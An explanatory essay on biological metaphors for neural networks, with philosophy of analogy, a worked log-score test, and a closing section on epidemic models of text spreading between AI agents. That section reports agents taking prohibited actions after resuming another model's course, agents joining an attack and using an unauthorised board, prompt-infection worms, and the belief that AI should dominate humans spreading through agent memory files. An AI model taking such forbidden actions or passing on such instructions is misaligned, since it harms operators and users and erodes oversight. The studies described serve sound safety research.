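# Biological metaphors for neural networks: infection, recombination and epigenetics

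## Neural networks and the biological terms applied to them

Researchers and commentators often describe neural networks in words from biology. They write that a prompt "infects" a model, that two merged models have "offspring", or that a small add-on to a model works like an "epigenetic mark". Some of these phrases are only shorthand, but others imply that a network will behave in some respect as genes or viruses do. Judging whether it does takes some knowledge of where a network's behaviour comes from and what the borrowed words mean to a biologist.

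### How a neural network works and where it can change

A neural network is a long calculation that chains together many simple units, called neurons, in layers. Each unit takes in some numbers x, multiplies each one by a weight w, adds up the products and puts the sum through a simple function f:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

The outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next. A large language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, takes in text as numbers and gives a probability for each word or piece of a word that might come next. To write a sentence, the program picks one of these, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

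The term "neuron" is itself borrowed from biology. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described nerve cells as logic devices that are either on or off, and artificial networks grew out of their scheme. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* quotes the historian Matthew Cobb calling that scheme "complete rubbish" as a description of nervous systems, and reports that a modern network needs five to eight layers of units to match the complexity of one biological neuron. The networks still work, so a biological comparison can be useful in engineering without being accurate.

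There are four places where someone can change what a language model does.

Developers first train the base model. Its weights start as random numbers. A training program feeds the network text, measures the error in its prediction of each next piece, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced that error. In symbols, each weight w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the error and η sets the step size. The developer stops after a very large number of these steps, and the weights stay fixed while people use the model.

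Fine-tuning resumes the same procedure on a smaller, chosen set of examples. *Inherited Weights* (2026), which measures what later models inherit from a shared ancestor, notes that fine-tuning commonly alters only a small fraction of the information in the weights. On this account, the model acquires its knowledge in the original training, and fine-tuning mostly teaches it a format for its answers. The paper lists five things a descendant inherits, including the base model's cultural defaults, any hidden backdoors and the terms of its licence. "Inherit" therefore already covers two quite different processes, since the licence terms carry over by law, while a backdoor carries over when the weights are copied.

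An adapter adds a small set of trained weights to a base model without changing the model's own weights. In the most common design, the added weights form two thin matrices, B and A, and the layer uses W + BA in place of its original matrix W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter with an inner width of 8 holds 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Removing the adapter restores the base model exactly.

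The context is the text that the model receives when it is used, including instructions and earlier messages. It changes the model's behaviour without changing the weights, and its effect ends with the conversation unless something saves the text and feeds it in again. Agents, which are language models that act over many steps with tools, memory or messages to other models, often save this text in memory files.

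Developers also make new models by merging, which combines the weights of two or more existing models. The simplest method averages the weights at each position, which requires the weights at that position to have the same function in every model.

### Gene, genome, phenotype, replicator

A gene is, roughly, a stretch of DNA that a cell uses to make a particular product, usually a protein. Discoveries since the 1970s have made an exact definition difficult. The genome is all of an organism's DNA. The phenotype is everything observable about the organism, including its shape, chemistry and behaviour, and it results from the genome and the environment together.

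A replicator is a pattern that causes copies of itself and passes its variations on to them. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) treats reproduction, heritable variation and differences in reproductive success as requirements for Darwinian evolution. A model that copies its own weight file reproduces perfectly. Because its copies do not vary, selection cannot act on them, and the lineage cannot evolve however many copies it makes.

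### Olah's catalogue

Chris Olah's *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021) is a convenient list of the comparisons. Olah studies what goes on inside trained networks, a field called interpretability, and he thinks that biology draws attention to internal detail, while physics draws it to large-scale trends. He calls the list a rough note that he might not stand by after more thought, asks readers to take it with "a big grain of salt", and warns that as a layman in biology he may have misunderstood something.

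Some neural networks use the same weights in many places. A convolutional network, for instance, applies one small set of weights at every position in an image. Olah compares this to segmentation, in which an animal's body repeats the same unit, and to the cells of a body, which all carry the same DNA. In each case a short description produces a large structure. He says the main difference is that engineers usually design the repetition in a network, whereas segmentation evolved without a designer.

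Another entry compares neurons to genes. Biologists call a gene pleiotropic when it has several unrelated effects, and interpretability researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it does several unrelated things. Olah says only that one field might have lessons for the other. Both facts are awkward, but the resemblance is not yet a basis for predictions about either genes or neurons.

Olah extends the comparison with species by picturing the network as an ecosystem in which features compete for niches. A feature, in this literature, is a property of the input that some part of the network responds to, such as a curve or a dog's head. Suppose that two circuits (small groups of connected neurons) compute nearly the same feature. The better one does more to reduce the error, so training gradually stops reinforcing the other, and its neurons eventually become part of a different circuit. Olah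 then asks whether larger models hold more "biodiversity", which someone could try to count.

Convergent evolution is another borrowed term. Bats and dolphins developed echolocation independently, and networks that different people train separately tend to form the same features and circuits. Olah notes that echolocation is an ability of the whole animal, whereas a shared feature is internal and more like two lineages evolving the same chemical. The comparison suggests that the next network will have familiar features. Machine learning alone gives the same expectation, since similar data and a similar training objective ought to have similar solutions, so finding those features is not separate evidence for the biological comparison.

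The comparison with transcription networks, in which genes switch one another on and off, is probably more substantial. Systems biologists analyse these networks by looking for small recurring patterns of connection, and Olah reports the same patterns in image networks. A circuit for recognising dog heads that face left or right contains a version of the "toggle switch", in which two elements suppress each other. Another recurring pattern simplifies some early vision circuits by as much as 50 times. Researchers can therefore borrow a method from biology as well as a term. The method only partly transfers, because the classic techniques assume that most elements are not connected to each other, and in a neural network most of them are.

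Olah also uses the term "fast learning" for mechanisms that let an organism adapt within its lifetime, whereas evolution works over generations. He includes the nervous system, the immune system and epigenetics, the chemical marks on DNA that alter which genes a cell uses. European holly, for example, grows pricklier leaves after animals graze on it, apparently through epigenetic changes. Olah compares these mechanisms to the ability of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to pick up a new task from a few examples in its context, though he calls the likeness very rough.

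### The same weights as DNA and as body

Olah's entries match biology to neural networks in different ways. The counterpart of genetic material is the weights in one entry, neurons in another and features in a third. A feature is compared to a gene, a species or something like a tiny vein, and the whole model to an organism, a brain, an ecosystem or a web of genes inside a cell. These differences are reasonable in a list of separate suggestions, but a conclusion from one entry does not automatically apply to another. For example, genes compete across a population of organisms over generations, while features compete inside a single network during a single training run.

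The weights are the most confusing part to place, because Olah matches them with DNA when he discusses repeated structure and, with a question mark, with the body when he compares interpretability to anatomy. Weights are like DNA in that they are copied from one model to another, as DNA passes from parent to child, and behaviour arises from them together with the context. They are like a body in that they grow, through a long process, from something much shorter, the training code and data. Fine-tuning alters the genome on the DNA reading, while on the body reading it is more like exercise or schooling, and the next generation inherits the training code and data.

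Hintze built both versions with very small language models. In one, the genome is a 1,791-byte text that runs as a program and trains a new network of about 1.2 million weights to write out the same text. Training stands for development, and the weights are the grown body. Any error the network makes in writing the text is a mutation. Over three generations, 14 or 15 of every 20 offspring texts were exact copies, and every error in the others was fatal, because almost any change breaks a program. Hintze then added passages that the computer copies but never executes. A harmless error in one of these passages passed to all 20 of the mutant's offspring, which shows that the variation is heritable.

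In the other version, the weights are the genome, and a program that they express copies and mutates them. Making a copy then takes no more work than duplicating a file. These lineages collapsed, froze, or adapted a little and stalled, whereas selection improved the lineages with a text genome. Results from models this small are weak evidence of what a commercial system would do. But the comparison shows that the choice of genome is more than a question of wording, because the source of variation, the work of copying and the result all differed between the two versions.

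*LLM DNA* (2025) uses "DNA" in another sense, to mean a compact numerical summary of how a model behaves, and tests it on 305 models. Under its definition, models with similar DNA must have similar characteristics, and a small change to a model must not change its DNA. Real DNA does not meet the second requirement, because altering one letter produces a different sequence even if the change has no effect. A summary of behaviour is closer to what biologists call phenotype, and "fingerprint" might have been a better word.

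### Code, program and genome

"Genome" seems to suit a file of weights partly because biologists had already described the genome in the language of machines. According to *Scientific iconoclasm and active imagination*, the physicist Erwin Schrödinger wrote of a "Morse code" of life. In 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick called the sequence of bases in DNA "the code that carries the genetical information". *Out of date* summarises the historian Lily Kay's view that, starting in the mid-1940s, such terms came from electronic computing, information theory and cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and animals) rather than from genetics.

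"Program" followed in 1961, in two articles whose history Peluffo (2015) traces in *The "Genetic Program"*. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr openly borrowed the term from computing to describe purpose in living things without mysticism, since programmed machines act purposefully without anything mystical in them. It is less certain that François Jacob and Jacques Monod, who wrote of a "co-ordinated program of protein synthesis", also borrowed from computing. The French word can also mean a schedule, as for a conference, and one historian thinks they meant it in this sense.

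Machine terms have had mixed results in biology. Szymanski's *Reading meatphors in DNA (and RNA)* describes how information theorists treated the genetic code as a problem in cryptography, without success. Heinrich Matthaei and Marshall Nirenberg made the breakthrough in the laboratory in 1961, when they found that RNA made only of the base uracil yields a protein chain made only of the amino acid phenylalanine. Yet biologists kept the vocabulary of letters, reading and editing, and have done a great deal of practical work with it. According to *'Genetic Coding' Reconsidered*, "genetic code" can now serve as a plain label for the table that matches triplets of RNA bases to amino acids.

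The description of DNA as a program remains in dispute. *Biophysics and systems biology* argues that DNA is better seen as a database, because much of the logic of a living system lies outside it. Calcott (2020), in *A Roomful of Robovacs*, replies that the critics have too narrow an idea of a program, as something that takes its input, runs through fixed steps and stops. A robot vacuum cleaner also runs a program, but its path through the house depends on what it bumps into, and the code doesn't list the steps of that path. Calcott thinks that genes resemble many copies of such an interactive program, each responding to the others.

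Computer scientists have used genetic algorithms, which breed solutions by copying, mutation and selection, since at least the 1970s, and now they call a network's weights a genome. If they mean a master plan that fixes the organism in advance, they are taking back an image that biology first took from machines. Keller (2015), in *Cognitive functions of metaphor in the natural sciences*, considers that image out of date and sees the genome as more like a sensitive device that regulates the making of proteins in response to constantly changing signals. A network whose output depends on its context may fit that description rather well, but comparing weights to such a device is different from comparing them to a master plan.

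*Metaphors in AI and genomics*, a post on the science-communication blog Making Science Public, describes a general pattern in which genomics takes its basic terms from technology (code, blueprint), while AI takes its own from the human mind (learning, attention, memory). A later post, *Sandboxes and moats* (2026), adds that genetic metaphors refer to molecules that scientists understand, whereas many AI metaphors don't stand for anything more literal. That claim is too sweeping for the terms in this field, because weights, adapters and contexts have exact definitions, and a comparison that uses them can be checked. It does apply to "persona", a stable character that a model displays in conversation, which nobody has described as exactly.

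### The comparisons and their mappings

Recent authors usually define their biological comparisons more precisely than Olah did. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, count an agent as infected once it adopts an idea or goal that leads it to pass the same idea on. The essay *Persona Parasitology* treats an underlying meme as the replicator and the persona as its symptom, so nothing about the meme can be inferred from a friendly persona. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a survey of models on the sharing site Hugging Face, a mutation is any difference between a fine-tuned model and its parent in a recorded trait such as language, task or licence. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used the anatomical comparison in the title of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The table lists these mappings but does not cover how to tell a comparison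 that predicts from one that only describes.

| Comparison | What stands for what | Where the change sits |
|---|---|---|
| Infection between agents | virus = an idea or goal in text; host = an agent; route = messages and memory files | context |
| Parasitism | parasite = a self-spreading meme; symptom = the persona; hosts = models and their users | context, and people |
| Infection and inoculation in training | infectious material = training examples that carry a trait; host = the model trained on them; inoculation = a deliberate measure during training that limits the trait's spread | weights |
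| Recombination | parents = two models; genes = weights at corresponding positions; offspring = the merged model | weights |
| Drift, inbreeding and ancestry | generations = successive models; mutation = a changed trait; inbreeding = training on the output of earlier models | weights and training data |
| Epigenetics | DNA = the base model's weights; marks = prompts, stored memory or adapters | context and adapters |
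| Anatomy and physiology | organism = the trained network; organs, tissues or cells = its features and circuits | none: the comparison describes a finished network |

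## What separates a predictive analogy from a description

Matching "virus" to "idea" and "host" to "agent" translates one vocabulary into another, but it does not yet make a claim about neural networks that could turn out to be false. Whether it leads to such a claim depends on what the writer means by the comparison, and people use "metaphor" to mean at least four different things.

### Label, analogy, mathematical model, mechanism

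Suppose that a trait appears in one language model and later in another, and someone writes that the trait is infectious.

"Infectious" may be only a short, vivid label for "turned up in a second model." In that case, "spreading" would have worked as well, and no experimental result would be a reason to prefer one word over the other.

The writer may instead be offering an analogy that suggests hypotheses. Diseases have incubation periods, so perhaps the trait also takes time to appear, which would need testing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives an example from pharmacology. In 1934, Schaumann was testing compounds against spasms when he saw that meperidine made the tails of mice curve into an S, which until then only morphine had done. He guessed that meperidine might also relieve pain as morphine does. The analogy gave him a reason to test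 this, and tests on animals and then on people confirmed it.

The claim that two systems share a mathematical model is stronger, because it means that one equation describes both. The voltage difference along a wire equals the current times a constant (Δv = iR), and the pressure difference along a pipe equals the rate of flow times a constant (Δp = V̇k). When two systems match like this, engineers can measure a quantity in one and calculate its counterpart in the other. For the infectious trait, the claim might be that each model with the trait passes it to R others, so that there are Rⁿ new cases in the nth round. A chain letter can follow the same equation, so following it does not make something a virus.

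A stronger claim is that two systems share a mechanism, meaning that the same kinds of parts and steps produce the result in both. Water and electric current do not share a mechanism, although their equations match. Hintze's text genomes arguably do share one with biological evolution, because their copying errors are heritable, so "mutation" is hardly a metaphor there. A shared mechanism supports predictions about interventions. If a trait spreads by a particular step, blocking that step should stop the spread. A shared growth curve does not support such a specific prediction, because many mechanisms can produce the same curve.

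Writers go wrong when they have evidence for one of these claims but draw conclusions from another. For example, they might treat a good fit to an epidemic curve as proof that models catch traits the way people catch influenza.

### When an analogy supports its conclusion

An analogical argument starts from known similarities between a familiar system, the source, and a less familiar one, the target. It concludes that the target probably has some further feature of the source. The philosopher Mary Hesse, who developed ideas from John Maynard Keynes, sorted the features into three groups. The positive analogy contains the known similarities, the negative analogy the known differences, and the neutral analogy the features of the source that may or may not have a counterpart in the target.

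In an imagined case where influenza is the source and the trait is the target, the positive analogy might include passing from one carrier to another. The negative analogy includes a developer's ability to reload an earlier copy of a model's weights, since a doctor cannot restore a patient to an earlier state. The neutral analogy includes the question of whether a model that has lost the trait is then protected against it. All the predictions come from the neutral analogy, because the other two contain only what people already know.

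Hesse set three requirements for a sound argument from analogy. The two systems must share observable properties. In the source, those properties must be causally connected to the predicted feature. The target must not be known to lack any essential property of the source. In her view, the comparison of heat with a fluid failed the last requirement once physicists discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

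The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers all three too strict. Mathematicians use analogies in which nothing is observable. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory and predicted that pointed metal would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and attraction to pointed metal, but he proposed an experiment to test the prediction.

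In *Structure-Mapping* (1983), the psychologist Dedre Gentner explains which similarities matter in an analogy by separating attributes, which belong to one object, from relations, which hold between objects. When people compare an atom to the solar system, they infer that the electron revolves around the nucleus as a planet revolves around the sun, but not that the nucleus is yellow. They also carry over the relation "more massive than" from the sun and planet to the nucleus and electron, but not "hotter than". Gentner argues that this is because people prefer to carry over whole systems of connected relations, and mass is connected with force, distance and motion, so that changing one changes the others. She calls a match in attributes without relations, like that between a sunflower and the sun, a "mere appearance match", and it explains very little.

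*Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) defines analogy as one system of relations that holds across different elements, whether or not the elements are alike. On this view, the comparison with infection can hold even though a prompt has no protein shell. It would be seriously weakened if contact with a carrier made no difference to a model's chance of acquiring the trait, because that relation is the core of the comparison.

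An analogy can share structure with its target and still predict badly. "Has the same colour as" has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", and swans of one colour often gather in groups, but this is no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so. A closer structural match can even mislead. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which some people have taken as a sign that simple life might exist on Mars. Present-day Mars is more like Antarctica than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago was, but cold is bad for life, so the earlier Mars was a more likely place for it.

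In his 2010 account, Paul Bartha deals with such cases by starting from the connection inside the source, and he sets two conditions. The first, prior association, requires a clear connection in the source between the known similarities and the predicted feature. The second, potential for generalization, requires reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no known critical difference to prevent it.

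Whether a comparison with immunity is reasonable for a language model depends on how the model is changed after an attack. People who recover from many kinds of infection are protected afterwards because their immune systems keep a record of the pathogen. This connection between record and protection is the prior association. A model with fixed weights and no saved context keeps no record of an attack, so the connection has no counterpart and the argument that the model will resist later attacks fails. The argument is worth considering if developers fine-tune the model on records of the attack or an agent saves notes about it.

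Even an argument that meets Bartha's conditions establishes only that a hypothesis deserves investigation. This is because, in Bayesian reasoning, new evidence changes the probability of a hypothesis, but the similarities in an analogy are usually already known when someone lists them. They can justify taking a hypothesis seriously at the start, but further support has to come from observing the target. The philosopher John Norton is more sceptical. He argues that no general rule separates good analogies from bad ones, and that each inference rests on particular facts about the systems being compared.

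### Metaphors that are useful before they are precise

This may seem too much to ask of a new metaphor. In *Metaphor and theory change*, a chapter first published in 1979, Richard Boyd (1993) defends metaphors whose meaning scientists have yet to work out. He built on the philosopher Max Black's argument that a metaphor applies a whole set of associated ideas to its subject, rather than just stating a definite similarity. As Sørensen, Thellefsen and Dewi (2021) explain, Boyd called a metaphor theory-constitutive when it expresses an explanation that scientists cannot yet put any other way. The vagueness of such a metaphor gives them a reason to investigate what the similarity consists of.

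Darwin's work fits this description fairly well. In a letter of 1860 he wrote that the analogy with domestic breeding made natural selection probable in "some very slight degree", and that he then tested whether the hypothesis explained a large number of facts. He did this without knowing what the units of inheritance were, and waiting for a complete mapping would have delayed the test for a long time.

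Making Science Public counts "attention" among the theory-constitutive metaphors of AI. In a language model, the word now names an exact calculation of how much each piece of the context contributes to the next step. Someone could use the formula without knowing the everyday word. Boyd's defence of such metaphors applies to the period before a term has an exact definition like this.

Some analogies in the same history failed. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought of atoms as tuning forks and searched the light atoms emit for the frequency patterns of a vibrating fork. Quantum theory later explained that light in an entirely different way. The search was still worthwhile because the physicists expected something specific and could see that they had not found it. It is worse when an analogy becomes entrenched because researchers keep collecting the kind of data that suits it.

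In his reply to Boyd, *Metaphorical imprecision and the “top-down” research strategy*, Pylyshyn (1993) agrees that some imprecision helps a young theory, but he means imprecision about what a term refers to, not about the logic. He adds that where people disagree, "aiming at" something is no substitute for a detailed argument. The philosopher Susan Haack takes a middle position, that metaphor is useful to scientific work but not essential. Boyd's own thesis is also limited, since Boyd (1979) was writing about relatively mature sciences, and the study of large language models is hardly one of those.

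A metaphor of this kind can also fail, so Boyd's position is less permissive than it sounds. Cummiskey (1992), in *Reference Failure and Scientific Realism*, uses the example of phlogiston, the substance that chemists once believed burning things give off. Oxygen caused the effects that led them to coin the word. If a term referred to whatever prompted its use, "phlogiston" would have meant oxygen, and no scientific term could be empty. Cummiskey's solution is that the metaphor limits what the term can refer to. The term succeeds if research finds something roughly like what the metaphor implies, and is otherwise empty. By this standard, researchers would have to find a process roughly like infection to show that infection occurred, and not just that something made a trait appear in a second model.

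Boyd is persuasive about where hypotheses come from, and a vague metaphor can deserve some years of work. But that does not mean the metaphor has added any knowledge about its subject before that work begins.

### A four-part test

The argument for a stricter standard has four premises:

1. Unless a comparison fixes the mapping, so that it is clear what in the network stands for what in the organism, nobody can derive a claim about networks from it.
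2. Unless it implies some observation in advance, it only redescribes what people already know.
3. Unless a rival account without the comparison fails to imply that observation, the observation is no reason to prefer the comparison.
4. Unless its supporters say what would count against it, no result can count in its favour.

So a comparison adds knowledge about networks only if it meets all four conditions. One that fails any of them may still be a good label or a useful source of ideas.

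The first premise is easiest to defend where a single word has several meanings. *Why AI research needs the philosophy of science*, by the blogger elsiejang1, describes the philosopher Lucie Laplane's finding that biologists used "stemness", the property that is supposed to make a cell a stem cell, for four different kinds of property. Different cancer therapies implicitly target different ones, and distinguishing them helped to explain why a therapy works on some cancers and not on others. Boyd's supporters can reply that requiring a complete mapping would end the research before it started. That seems right, but the premise only requires defining the terms that appear in the prediction. Someone who predicts that a trait will pass between models has to say what counts as the trait and as passing, but doesn't have to say what in a network corresponds to a fever.

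In the second premise, an account predicts a result "in advance" if nobody used that result to build or adjust the account, even if the result was already known. Astronomers knew of an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit decades before Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for it in 1915, and physicists rightly treated the match as strong evidence. The theory had no adjustable number that Einstein could have set to get the right answer. A prediction dated before the result is the easiest way to prove that nobody used the result.

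The third premise depends on the choice of rival account, since any comparison looks good against a weak one. A biological comparison should be tested against the best plain account in terms of weights, training data and context. Olah's comparison with convergent evolution does not improve on that account's predictions. Two accounts with the same predictions can still differ in value, because one may be easier to think with. A biologist's vocabulary may well lead someone to an experiment that an engineer would have missed. The comparison then deserves credit for suggesting the experiment, but the result supports both accounts equally.

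For the fourth premise there is a short proof. Let H be the hypothesis and E the predicted observation. The present probability of H is an average of what it would be after seeing E and after not seeing it:

P(H) = P(E)·P(H|E) + P(not E)·P(H|not E)

If observing E would raise the probability of H, then not observing E must lower it, as long as both outcomes are possible. Supporters who count every possible result as a success must therefore be wrong about some of them. Elsiejang1 reports an argument that the strong scaling hypothesis, which holds that new cognitive abilities will emerge in larger systems, is not falsifiable as it stands. If the hypothesis doesn't specify a model size, no missing ability can refute it, because the ability might always appear in a larger model. Critics of interpretability research make similar complaints about explanations of networks' inner workings.

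### No hypothesis faces a test alone

A well-known objection to the fourth premise is that a failed prediction never refutes a single hypothesis. Pierre Duhem made this point about physics in 1906, and W. V. O. Quine extended it to all knowledge in 1951. To derive an observation O from a hypothesis H, a scientist also needs auxiliary hypotheses A about such things as the instruments and experimental conditions. If O does not occur, it follows only that H or at least one of the hypotheses in A is false.

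If the trait does not appear in a second model, traits may not spread in that way. Or the questionnaire may have been too crude to detect the trait, the second model may have received too few examples, or the first model may never have had the trait. A supporter of the infection account can keep it by blaming any of these last three problems.

This objection defeats the simple form of falsifiability, in which one failed prediction refutes a theory. The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed that we instead judge how a theory changes in response to failures. He objected to changes that repair the old failure and imply nothing new. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and added an unseen planet. His addition implied where to point a telescope, and in 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within about a degree of that place. Le Verrier later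 proposed another unseen planet, which astronomers named Vulcan, to explain Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever confirmed it. Both changes were legitimate when he proposed them, because both implied where else to look.

The comparison is still falsifiable enough to keep the fourth premise. Researchers can test many auxiliary hypotheses separately, for instance by giving the questionnaire to models known to have the trait. The better supported these hypotheses are, the more a failed prediction counts against the main hypothesis. Supporters can also state beforehand which excuses for failure they will accept. The premise requires only that some results would count against the comparison, not that a single result would settle the matter.

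### Ten pairs of models

In an invented example, similar to experiments researchers have run, an experimenter has ten pairs of models. In each pair, one model has a trait and the other trains on its output. The two models share a base model in five of the pairs but not in the other five.

An account based on infection alone gives a 0.9 probability that the trait will pass between the models in each pair, because every receiving model has been exposed. A rival account gives 0.9 for pairs with a common base and 0.1 for the rest. The experimenter records these predictions before running the experiment. The trait passes in all five pairs with a common base and in none of the others.

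The log score is a standard way to compare such forecasts. For each pair, it takes the probability that the account gave to what actually happened, and adds up the logarithms:

score = Σ log₂ p(what happened)

A perfect forecast scores 0, and worse forecasts score further below 0. Since log₂ 0.9 is about −0.15 and log₂ 0.1 is about −3.32, the bare infection account loses about 0.8 bits on the five pairs it got right and 16.6 bits on the five it got wrong, for a total score of about −17.4. The rival gave 0.9 to the actual result in all ten pairs and scores about −1.5. The difference is nearly 16 bits, so the results were 59,049 (9⁵) times as probable on the rival account.

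That figure is valid only if the pairs are independent, and it compares only these two accounts. If the common-base pairs also came from a single developer, the results would support "same developer" just as well.

A supporter of the infection account now says that some hosts are resistant, which is a sensible claim about diseases and appears to repair the account completely. If the supporter labels the five models that did not acquire the trait as resistant and gives each a 0.1 probability of acquiring it, the account's score rises to −1.5, equal to the rival's.

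But the supporter chose the labels by looking at the results. There are 1,024 ways to label ten models as resistant or not, and for every possible outcome, one of them gives a score of −1.5. If the trait had passed only in the pairs *without* a common base, the supporter could have called the other five models resistant and got the same score. This is accommodation, and the score reflects the supporter's freedom to choose labels rather than knowledge of the models.

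The supporter could have used resistance to forecast the results before seeing them. If half of all models are resistant and nobody knows which, the chance that the trait passes in any given pair is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Ten such forecasts score −10, which is the best score on these results for any account that gives every pair the same chance.

| Account | Common-base pairs | Other pairs | Log score |
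|---|---|---|---|
| Bare infection | 0.9 | 0.9 | −17.4 |
| Common base needed | 0.9 | 0.1 | −1.5 |
| Half of hosts resistant, which ones unknown | 0.5 | 0.5 | −10.0 |
| Resistant hosts chosen after the results | 0.9 | 0.1 | −1.5, but not a forecast |

A virologist might fairly object that the bare account is a caricature, since viruses enter only cells with suitable receptors and not every exposure causes an infection. Someone who had matched "receptor" to "base model" before the experiment would have made the same numerical predictions as the rival and deserved the same score. The results would then give no reason to prefer either account, and the virologist would need a further prediction on which the two differ.

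Resistance can also yield a real prediction. A resistant host stays resistant from one exposure to the next, whereas a common base is a property of a pair of models. The experimenter can therefore take the five models that did not acquire the trait and train each one on the output of a new source model that has the trait and shares that model's base. The chance of transfer in each pair is still 0.1 if the models themselves are resistant, but rises to 0.9 if a common base is what matters. If none of the five acquires the trait, the resistance account would score about −0.8 on the new pairs and the common-base account about −16.6.

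## Infection as text copied between AI agents

Researchers have developed the infection metaphor most fully for text that passes between AI agents. They count infected agents, draw transmission trees and estimate the same quantities that epidemiologists estimate for SARS. The reliability of those numbers depends on how well the researchers define infection.

### Infection, broadcast and common cause

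In the strict sense, an infection needs a replicator (here a piece of text), hosts, and a route between them. The new hosts must also pass the text on without further help from the original source.

Much ordinary influence doesn't count as infection because the recipients don't pass the text on. If one agent persuades fifty others and none of them persuades anyone else, that is a broadcast. Fifty agents might also make the same mistake because they all read the same web page, in which case the mistake has a common cause. The number of affected agents can rise quickly in both cases, so a rise doesn't show that agents are infecting each other.

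In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) propose that groups of agents can get out of control through an epidemic of this kind. In their tests, agents took prohibited actions on 0–5% of normal tasks, but on 40–95% when they resumed work in which another model had already started on the prohibited course. The researchers also passed data between two nominally separate software containers. These tests show that susceptible hosts and routes of transmission can exist, but Wu and colleagues point out that neither test shows a self-sustaining outbreak.

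The same caution applies to a real incident. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, and roughly 1,200 used an unauthorised message board. Nobody can say whether use of the board spread by contagion, because the agents may have told each other about it, had the same inputs, or found it independently.

### The epidemic equations

The standard model of an epidemic, which William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published in 1927, divides a population of N into the susceptible (S), the infected (I) and the recovered (C, to keep the letter R free):

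dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

dC/dt = γI

Here β is the rate at which one infected host makes contacts that would infect a susceptible one, and γ is the rate of recovery, so an infection lasts 1/γ on average. At the start, almost all hosts are susceptible, and the reproduction number is R = β/γ, the rate of infectious contacts multiplied by the average length of an infection. Infections grow if β is larger than γ. As the number of susceptible hosts falls, R falls in proportion to S/N, and the epidemic shrinks once R is below 1. The equations assume that all hosts are alike and that any of them can meet any other.

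Computer scientists borrowed this approach long before they had language models. In *Directed-Graph Epidemiological Models of Computer Viruses* (1991), Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White put an epidemic model on a network, with arrows showing which computers could pass programs to which. No antivirus program catches everything, but they found that an imperfect defence can still prevent widespread infection if the infection rate stays below a threshold. A computer virus also meets the strict definition, because it is code that makes copies of itself, which make further copies on other machines.

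In 2024 several groups did something similar with language models. *Prompt Infection*, by Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari, described instructions that pass directly from one model to another. Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi showed instructions spreading among email assistants, and in *Agent Smith* an image in one agent's memory spread through simulated conversations between pairs of agents. Papadopoulos and colleagues note that in some of this work the storage system did the copying, because it keeps incoming material word for word. The comparison with infection can still hold, since a biological virus also relies on the cell to copy it. But the rate of spread then depends heavily on the storage system, and less on how persuasive the text is to a model.

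More recent papers also use epidemic equations. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) applies them to models and the shared text they train on, and *AgentWorm* (2026) uses them to project how attacks spread across a network of agents. *AgentWorm* assumes that an infected agent contacts five others in each cycle and multiplies five by the attack's measured success rate. This gives R = 5 × 0.84 = 4.20 for a very compliant model and 5 × 0.40 = 2.00 for the most cautious one. These values depend on the choice of five contacts. With two, the cautious model would have an R of 0.8 and the attack would die out. The paper also calculates a second version of R, which assumes that operators clean 5% of infected agents in each cycle and gives values between 21 and 32.

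### Teams of six and chains of pairs

The experiments that Papadopoulos and colleagues published in August 2026 measure spread more directly. Six agents share a coding project for 30 turns each. One starts with a belief and the goal of spreading it, and it can only send messages. The other five have ordinary coding tasks, a shared workspace and their own memory files. At the end, they are told that their context is about to disappear and get one last turn to save what is important to them. Another language model then scores each memory file from 0 to 3. Only a 3, which means the file clearly advocates the belief, counts as infection.

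Whether a belief spread depended on both the belief and the model. The belief that AI systems should dominate humans spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Concern for the welfare of AI systems spread much more widely, except among DeepSeek V3.2 agents, which did not write the belief to memory. The researchers attribute this mainly to limited ability, so a low score on this measure does not always mean that a model resisted the belief.

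The belief's spread also depended on the network's layout. In one layout, the first agent could message all five others. In the other, it could message only one, which had to pass the belief to the rest, and this happened in few trials. In the first layout, some agents that started without the belief did recruit others, but the first agent did much of the spreading itself, so by the strict definition these runs were partly broadcasts.

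The second experiment removes the broadcaster. Two agents exchange messages for ten turns each, and then the system wipes their context, leaving only their files. An agent counts as infected if its files contain the text and are likely to make the agent spread it when it next starts. Each infected agent then meets new, uninfected agents. If it meets c agents and infects each with probability p, it infects R = cp agents on average, so the text spreads when c is greater than 1/p.

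For four texts that lead agents to carry out an action, the first agent passed the text on in 61% of its meetings. Most later carriers kept the text in a file that the system adds to their instructions at every start, and they passed it on in 55% of meetings. The other 12% kept it elsewhere and passed it on in 17%, usually failing because they never brought the subject up. The weighted average for later carriers is about 50%, so these texts would spread in a network where each agent meets more than two others. The experiment measures p, but it can't give R for any real network because the researchers set the number of meetings.

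In some chains the infection rate held steady while the content changed. A message about the rights of AI systems stopped mentioning rights and kept only the idea of a chain of minds that acknowledge one another. Another, about American dominance, turned into a note on how much agents depend on Linux. These later messages descended from the originals and still spread, so something replicated, but the second no longer promoted American dominance. Anyone reporting an infection rate therefore needs to state which part of the text has to survive.

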